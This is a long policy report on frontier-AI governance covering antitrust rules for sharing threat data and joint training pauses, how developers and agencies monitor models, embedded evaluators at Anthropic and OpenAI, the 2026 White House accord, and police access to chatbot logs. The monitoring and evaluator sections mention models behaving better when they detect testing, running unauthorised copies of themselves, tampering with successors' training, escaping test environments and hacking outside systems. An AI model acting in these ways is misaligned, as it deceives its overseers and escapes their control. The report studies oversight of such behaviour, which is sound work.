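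American developers would benefit from comparing evidence, because each may see only a few hundred suspicious accounts. The pattern becomes clear when they combine network addresses, payment details and types of question. But the 2015 Act may not protect this sharing. Its definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it may not cover someone who distills a model through ordinary paid accounts without breaking any security measure. The case for protection would be stronger if the distiller used fake identities or stolen passwords. Daniel thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would "absolutely" add distillation attacks to them.

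Without the exemption, the rule of reason would apply, and it should allow a purely technical exchange. The risk arises if the developers then agree that none of them will sell to a certain company, instead of each reviewing the evidence and deciding under its own rules whether to block accounts. A court may see that agreement as a group boycott, which can be illegal in itself when the boycotters control something that a competitor needs.

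The court would also notice that the developers benefit commercially, since models trained by distillation compete with theirs at lower prices. Sharing an attack warning brings no such benefit. The government's advisory helps because every developer can read the same six names and decide for itself, but it doesn't authorise a joint refusal to deal.

### Agreeing to wait, and waiting alone

A joint agreement to delay training carries the most legal risk of these cases. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to start no new training runs for six months, three leading competitors would be limiting their output. A court could well treat that as illegal per se, which would expose them to criminal charges and to private lawsuits for triple damages.

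Developers would reply that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its members should not bid against each other because competitive bidding led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that customers want safer models and that no company can provide them while racing the others. That argument might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely on it.

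The closest precedents involve carmakers. In 1969 American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be holding back a technology that they believe could harm the public. That difference might reduce a fine, but the legal problem would remain, because competitors would still have agreed to slow their technical progress. EU courts sometimes allow restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but since 2023 they have refused when the restriction's main object is to limit competition.

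Agreeing on a common testing standard carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a delay. The companies could agree on how to test whether a model can escape its developer's control, publish the test, and let each developer decide what to do with the results. An agreement that nobody will train until everyone has passed would bring back most of the risk.

A company that decides by itself to delay training a model faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement between at least two parties. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

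The public announcement needs slightly more care than the delay itself. The FTC has brought cases against companies for inviting competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted. If Anthropic had offered to wait until March if Google did too, the statement would have looked like such an invitation. A company can normally announce a decision it has already made, with reasons that matter to customers and the public, without breaking the law. European officials could still ask whether a series of such announcements was helping the companies coordinate.

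A developer that delays on its own may also achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are roughly right, a delay by one developer is clearly legal but has very little effect, and a delay large enough to matter would need an agreement between developers, which antitrust law makes risky.

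### When the government takes part

A meeting at the White House is not necessarily safe under antitrust law, though many executives assume it is. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by pointing out that officials had known about it and encouraged it. If officials ask five developers to pause and the five then agree among themselves to do so, the agreement still needs a legal basis. Officials can also create a problem by passing on one company's secrets. A developer that tells CAISI its release date during a model test is not sharing it with competitors, but the date reaches a competitor anyway if an official repeats it.

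If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before a certain kind of training, antitrust law would not punish the companies for complying. Short of a mandate, the Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2023 reporting rule, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when the national defence is at stake. Companies that keep to the approved terms get a defence against antitrust claims, and the attorney general and the chair of the FTC must take part in the oversight. The government used this power in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI training, and the protection would not bind the European Commission.

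Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. In 2014, the department issued one for a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. Such a letter would suit an exchange of jailbreaks but would be less useful for a joint delay, because customers and competitors could still sue.

### Whether developers need an exemption

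Supporters of a wider exemption can argue that legal doubt slows companies down when they need to act within hours, and that an engineer who finds a dangerous jailbreak should not have to wait for a lawyer to decide whether it counts as a cyber threat. The 2015 Act has given security teams such an exemption for most of a decade, and it is not known to have been used as cover for price-fixing. On joint delays, supporters can add that no company can wait long without falling behind rivals that don't.

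Opponents can reply that most useful sharing is already legal. The Forum's members now exchange all three categories of information under a legal structure designed to satisfy antitrust law, and no enforcement case against such an exchange is publicly known. An exemption broad enough to cover release dates or training plans would also give a few very large companies a lawful way to limit competition. They might sincerely call a delay a safety measure even if it also gave them more time to earn money from their existing models. Their agreement could set the pace for everyone, including smaller developers, who already have less say in how the government reviews models.

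These arguments support different rules for warnings and for delays. Congress could add jailbreaks, evidence of distillation and dangerous biological capabilities to the 2015 Act's list of protected information and keep its ban on exchanging prices, customer data and future plans. That would remove most of the legal doubt with little harm to competition. A joint delay affects the market much more, so it should require a decision by public officials, with published terms, an end date and a way for excluded companies to object.

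## What monitoring frontier systems involves

A rule about testing, reporting or delaying a model works only if someone notices what the developer is doing. An agency could monitor five things: the computing power used in training, what the models can do, how the developer uses them internally, how customers use them, and how well the developer protects the weights. Developers hold most of the data on all five.

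### Computing power used in training

A developer can estimate the computation in a training run from two figures it already has, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the product of the two. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in California's law. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the estimate.

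If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also knows how many it used and for how long, though not necessarily what for. An agency with these records could learn of a very large training run months before there was a finished model to test. It could also check the developer's figures against electricity use and chip deliveries, which are hard to hide on this scale.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. Developers can also distil a stronger model's outputs, or let a model work longer on each answer, which improves the answers without adding to the training total.

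Lowering the computation threshold every year would help, but it would also bring in many companies whose models are far behind the leaders. The amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do, but an agency can know it before the model exists, so it is probably most useful for deciding which developers to look at more closely.

### Capabilities

Developers test their models repeatedly during training and keep most of the results. Agencies such as CAISI run their own tests before some releases, and outside groups test whatever the public can use. Researchers combine many tests into a single index to follow progress over time. An agency that received such scores every month could see, for example, that hacking ability was rising quickly, and warn hospitals and banks before the next release.

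Test scores miss any ability that nobody thought to test. They also may not predict how a model behaves once people are using it. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. Customers also connect models to tools and data that the testers never tried.

Even with a perfectly realistic test, rare behaviour is hard to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If customers run a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. When testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

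Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train for them, so scores may rise faster than the model's usefulness in ordinary work.

### Use inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before they sell it. Monitoring this use means recording which internal systems the model can reach, how often it tries to get around its controls and how much of the company's research it does. Normally only the developer has this information.

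Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage. A model whose aims differ from its developer's might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Tests of the finished product would reveal none of this, and Apollo adds that they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but it is right about that incident, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

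In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The main argument for such a rule is that if models do a growing share of the research, the next model may arrive sooner and be more capable than officials expect. A 30-day review or quarterly report designed for the old pace would then come too late.

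On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published the kind of figures a company might disclose. Its report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

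A success rate that doubles in seven months gives an agency reason to bring forward its next evaluation, and the breakdown suggests where people are still needed. But the figures cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. The success rate can rise with no improvement in the agents if researchers learn what they are good at and stop giving them anything else, and it can fall even as the agents improve if researchers give them more ambitious tasks. A company could also change how it estimates the time a person would need. A disclosure rule would therefore have to fix the definitions, and ideally a set of tasks, before anyone could compare two companies or two years.

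Success on tasks also doesn't show how much faster the company is progressing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate this at Anthropic, where its staff had access to internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

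The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and the estimate of a doubling are both right, Anthropic's progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

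AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that this applied only to well-specified tasks. These tasks have a clear right answer, unlike much of research.

The work also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but an official who read only that version would have been more certain than the company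 was.

The strongest objection to compulsory disclosure is that rivals could use the information. A developer that reveals which research jobs its agents do well shows competitors where to invest. Confidential reports to an agency would avoid most of this problem, and California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But those summaries needn't include the figures that would show how quickly research is speeding up.

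### Use by customers

Developers run filters over their logs of customers' conversations to find misuse. They can also look for patterns across accounts, such as 40 new users who pay with the same card and ask related questions about one company's network. Other companies may hold some of the data, for instance when a business runs the model through a cloud provider. If someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, nobody else has a record of how they use it.

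An agency could learn from reports on this use which attacks criminals are trying and whether the safeguards hold. It would miss people who divide a plan between several companies' models so that each request is harmless on its own. It would also receive many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a day, 100 of which involve planning serious harm. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others will flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. The company must then either have someone read many innocent people's chats, which raises privacy questions, or add more automatic checks, which will miss some of the dangerous conversations.

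### Security of the weights

The weights of a frontier model are files that a thief could copy. A developer can monitor who opens them, from which computer, and how much data leaves the network. One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief would need about 100 days to copy them all, and the developer could detect the theft during that time.

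The developer and any cloud provider it uses hold these records. With access to them, an agency could check whether too many employees can reach the weights, or link an unusual login to a foreign intelligence service it already tracks. But a theft leaves the original files in place, so a company with poor logs may never find out, and its reports will show no more problems than those of a well-protected rival. It is particularly hard to distinguish an employee who copies files as part of the job from one who copies them for someone else. Paying skilled attackers to attempt a theft would test the security better than reading the company's own account of it.

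### Who does the watching

A developer's own staff see the most of its systems and can act fastest. An engineer who notices an agent probing the network at night can shut it down within minutes. But the company may not act on what staff find if doing so would delay a product. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that case, the monitoring seems to have worked well enough to produce warnings, but executives could ignore them.

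An outside auditor doesn't report to the company's managers, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and may not rehire a difficult one. Auditors also tend to visit for a limited time and check what the company shows them.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. They can follow a model through training, ask an engineer what an odd result means and see how managers respond to a warning. But they depend on the company's permission to be there, and they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside.

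Government agencies are better placed than evaluators to demand information from developers. The EU AI Office can fine a company that refuses to provide it, and American security agencies know things about foreign attackers that no evaluator does. But no American agency has a general power to inspect a developer, and few officials anywhere have the skills to interpret a training log. For now, an agency would probably learn most by reading the findings of evaluators embedded at a developer, if the developer lets the evaluators write them down.

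### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

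According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR can publish its conclusions on safety without a veto from Anthropic, but the company can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

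METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That right is broader than the October announcement suggested, though an earlier agreement may have governed the work, which began in August. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

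METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning that depends on the redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

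The arrangement has at least produced some public disagreement, which suggests that METR was not only trying to please the company it was evaluating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

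Gyges (2026) takes a harsher view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

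Gyges was writing a month before the terms came out, and METR's later criticism of Anthropic weakens the charge that METR can't judge independently. The point about size holds up better, since the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks and included some 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The point about authority is correct, because a bank can't dismiss a government examiner, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access with no sanction beyond embarrassment.

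On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The company's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to settle disputes.

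Two of the assessors have described their plans. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce is in effect checking whether OpenAI's staff are measuring the right things, which an agency that receives only test scores can't do.

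Apollo Research considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses a request for certain logs, for example, readers should at least learn that Apollo's conclusions don't cover those logs.

OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and concedes that the pilot may lead to the fuller access. The difference matters most for problems nobody has anticipated. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow a surprising log entry into another team's system, while one with a fixed scope has to ask first, and the company then knows what the evaluator is looking for.

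### The September accord

OpenAI describes its pilot as a way to meet commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which explains the accord's title. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord.

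*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and make sure models don't break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people.

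The design resembles the way banks manage risk, and its main advantage is that a warning can reach the board in several ways. If a product manager suppresses a report about an agent that escaped its test environment, the internal team or the auditor can still take it to the board. However, none of the four layers requires a company to report anything to an agency. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

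The following week the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

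*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No federal law requires such reports, so the task force relies on informal pressure to get them, as with the review of models before release.

Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel them because federal law requires most firms to join and a government commission supervises the body. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could write good standards, but a developer that disliked them could leave.

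The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House published a timetable, which lists xAI as SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

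Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company announces a timetable by the end of December, but much of the rest is loosely defined. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors, and Stan adds that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task and keep the findings to itself without missing a deadline.

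The government cannot penalize a company for ignoring the accord. A developer that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might be sued for deception, but it can avoid that risk by saying nothing. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei called the agreement "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

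### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House has obtained similar promises before. Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI had made the earlier commitments.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covered more than the 2026 accord. The companies promised to test their models for dangers with outside experts, work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, reward people who found flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to employees who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats. As Mascellino describes them, the accord's four layers don't include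 weight security.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored one for each indicator its publications showed it had met, and zero for each of the others.

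The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The average for the commitment on weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. That commitment had three indicators, so the companies together documented about eight of a possible 48.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights. Some of the zeros also went to companies such as Palantir that mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that security was bad, but much better evidence that the public couldn't tell whether the companies had kept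 their promises, more than a year after making most of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. They recommend precise commitments that suit each type of company and that the public can verify.

The 2026 accord is more precise than the voluntary commitments of 2023, at least since the December timetable, and it covers fewer companies, most of which train frontier models. Some measures that were voluntary in 2023, such as securing the most powerful models, are now required by law in the EU or California. Outside evaluators now also work inside two leading developers, an arrangement that did not exist in 2023, and have published findings that one of the developers might have preferred to avoid.

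Public verification has improved least. Neither the accord nor the timetable requires a company to publish its auditor's conclusions or send them to an agency. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study on the accord in 2027, they would still depend on what each company chose to disclose. The White House could fix much of this by asking each signatory for a short public statement, without security details, that names the auditor, describes what the auditor could examine and lists unresolved problems.

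## When chatbot conversations reach the authorities

When a developer monitors its model for misuse, some of what it learns about its customers reaches the police or a security agency.

### From an automated flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Software first scans conversations, sorting text into categories such as threats and comparing uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff then read whatever the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation, which can help them judge the user's intent. For example, if a user asks how long the police take to reach a certain school, earlier messages might include a novelist's draft chapter or a list of classmates.

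The staff can dismiss the flag, close the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. Most cases of misuse end with a closed account, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not disclose which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these details.

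One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a message such as "yes, tomorrow" means little without the question it answers.

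Separate rules apply to child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that, according to OpenAI, reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though several can concern the same user or image.

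### Four routes to an agency

Information from chatbot conversations can reach an agency through a published threat report, a voluntary emergency disclosure, a warrant or subpoena, or an intelligence order. The main US law on such disclosures, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits when companies that carry or store people's messages may hand them over.

Threat reports describe how groups misused a model, usually without naming individuals. They are public, so agencies can read them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. No US law requires developers to publish these reports, and they are generally free to do so, although quoting a user's messages could breach the 1986 Act if it covers chatbots and none of its exceptions applies. Leaving out names doesn't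 always hide who someone is. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a report on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's colleagues could probably work out who it was.

The Act lets a company disclose messages without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's own referrals presumably rely on this exception. The police can also request an emergency disclosure, which the company may refuse. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one.

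Investigators can use a warrant or a subpoena to compel a company to hand over data. To get a warrant, they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. A subpoena usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance, but it gives them access to less data. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, requires a warrant or its equivalent for the text of conversations and accepts a subpoena for details such as a name or payment record. The company tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger.

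OpenAI received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other data rose from 224 to 620. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. They also exclude OpenAI's own referrals, which now seem to be more common than content requests. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter, compared with an average of 73 content requests per quarter earlier in the year.

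Intelligence orders are the most secret route. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court that sits in secret can order a company to hand over a person's messages if there is probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power. The FBI can also issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, but only for limited information identifying a user. Both the orders and the letters usually forbid the company to tell the user. Companies may legally publish only broad ranges for the number of requests they receive, so OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 national security requests for the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes its figures once a year, after a year's delay.

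### Whether a law from 1986 covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act protects messages on services that let people send and receive communications, such as email. A chatbot user sends messages only to the company's own computers, so a court could decide that the user isn't communicating with anyone. The Act also protects data that a company stores or processes for the public, a category that fits chatbots better. But this protection doesn't apply if the company may look at the data to provide other services, so conversations might not be protected if the developer's terms let it train new models on them.

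If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, no general federal statute prevents a developer from voluntarily giving any conversation to the police, even without an emergency. Users would then rely mainly on the developer's own policy for protection, and the developer can change that policy.

In lawsuits over a school shooting by a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI relied on the Act to argue that the shooter's conversations should stay sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the argument on 3 December 2026 and ordered the conversations released with narrow redactions, according to Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026). The dispute was about sealing court records, so it may not settle whether the police need a warrant for someone's chats.

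European law is generally stricter about disclosure, but it already requires companies to report some threats. Under the EU's data-protection law, a company needs a legal basis for every disclosure of personal data. The Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though governments can't require it to monitor everyone. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes a *Transparency Report 2025* under the Act, so it apparently accepts that the Act covers some of its services. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. Police requests about European users go to the Irish subsidiary, which requires an order authorised by a judge, except in emergencies.

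### What the US Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches and often requires a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, they lose some of that protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1976 to bank records and in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials, reasoning that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

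In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited the doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for such records because they reveal so much about a person's life and a phone creates them automatically as its owner carries it. The majority called its decision narrow and left the older rulings in place.

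*Carpenter* helps chatbot users because a year of conversations about an illness, a marriage and a debt can reveal more than a map of someone's movements, but it hurts them because they chose to type every word. Email may be a better comparison. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the police need a warrant to read messages held by an email provider. The government could reply that a chatbot company receives the message rather than just carrying it, and that the recipient of a letter has always been free to show it to the police. The argument for requiring a warrant seems stronger, because most people treat these conversations as private, but courts have yet to settle the question.

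### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A developer can scan its users' conversations for its own reasons and report what it finds. The police can then look at what its staff have already seen, but they may need a warrant to look at anything else. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against an officer who had opened email attachments that Google's software had flagged as child abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them first. OpenAI's human review therefore makes its referrals more useful in court, as well as more accurate.

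A company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent, which can happen without an order. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railway companies to give their staff certain drug tests. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the tests and their results, but it upheld the tests as reasonable. By contrast, courts have generally accepted mandatory reporting of child abuse material, because the law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

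If an official asks developers to be alert to users who plan violence, the request probably changes nothing, because developers already scan for such plans to protect the public and their own reputations. If the official instead sends a list of phrases about protests at immigration offices and asks who has typed them, a developer that searches for those phrases only because of the request would probably be acting for the government, and the search would need a warrant. The user's case would be stronger if the official also threatened the developer. If the White House task force extended its warning about incident reports to the monitoring of users, the warning would closely resemble the railway rules.

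A defendant could ask a court to exclude evidence from such a search, but someone whom the police investigated and never charged might not find out about the search.

### A warrant for one user's prompts

In October 2025 a federal warrant to OpenAI became public. While talking to an undercover agent, a man suspected of running child abuse websites had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts. Investigators used the warrant to seek that user's account details and other conversations from OpenAI.

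The system worked much as it should in this case, because a judge approved the search and it concerned one person whom investigators already had reason to suspect. The 1986 Act and the third-party doctrine hardly matter here, since a warrant satisfies the strictest reading of both.

A "reverse prompt" warrant, which would require a company to name everyone who had typed certain words, would be harder to justify. It might cover everyone who asked about a certain explosive last month, most of whom might be chemistry students and crime writers. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, asks whether prosecutors will seek out a judge willing to sign such a warrant, and how well OpenAI can search all its users' chats for a phrase. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify a particular account, but a court can overrule that policy. In a 2023 precedent involving Google searches, Colorado's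 supreme court let prosecutors use evidence from a warrant for everyone who had searched for the address of a house where an arson attack killed five people. The court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide that all such warrants are lawful.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

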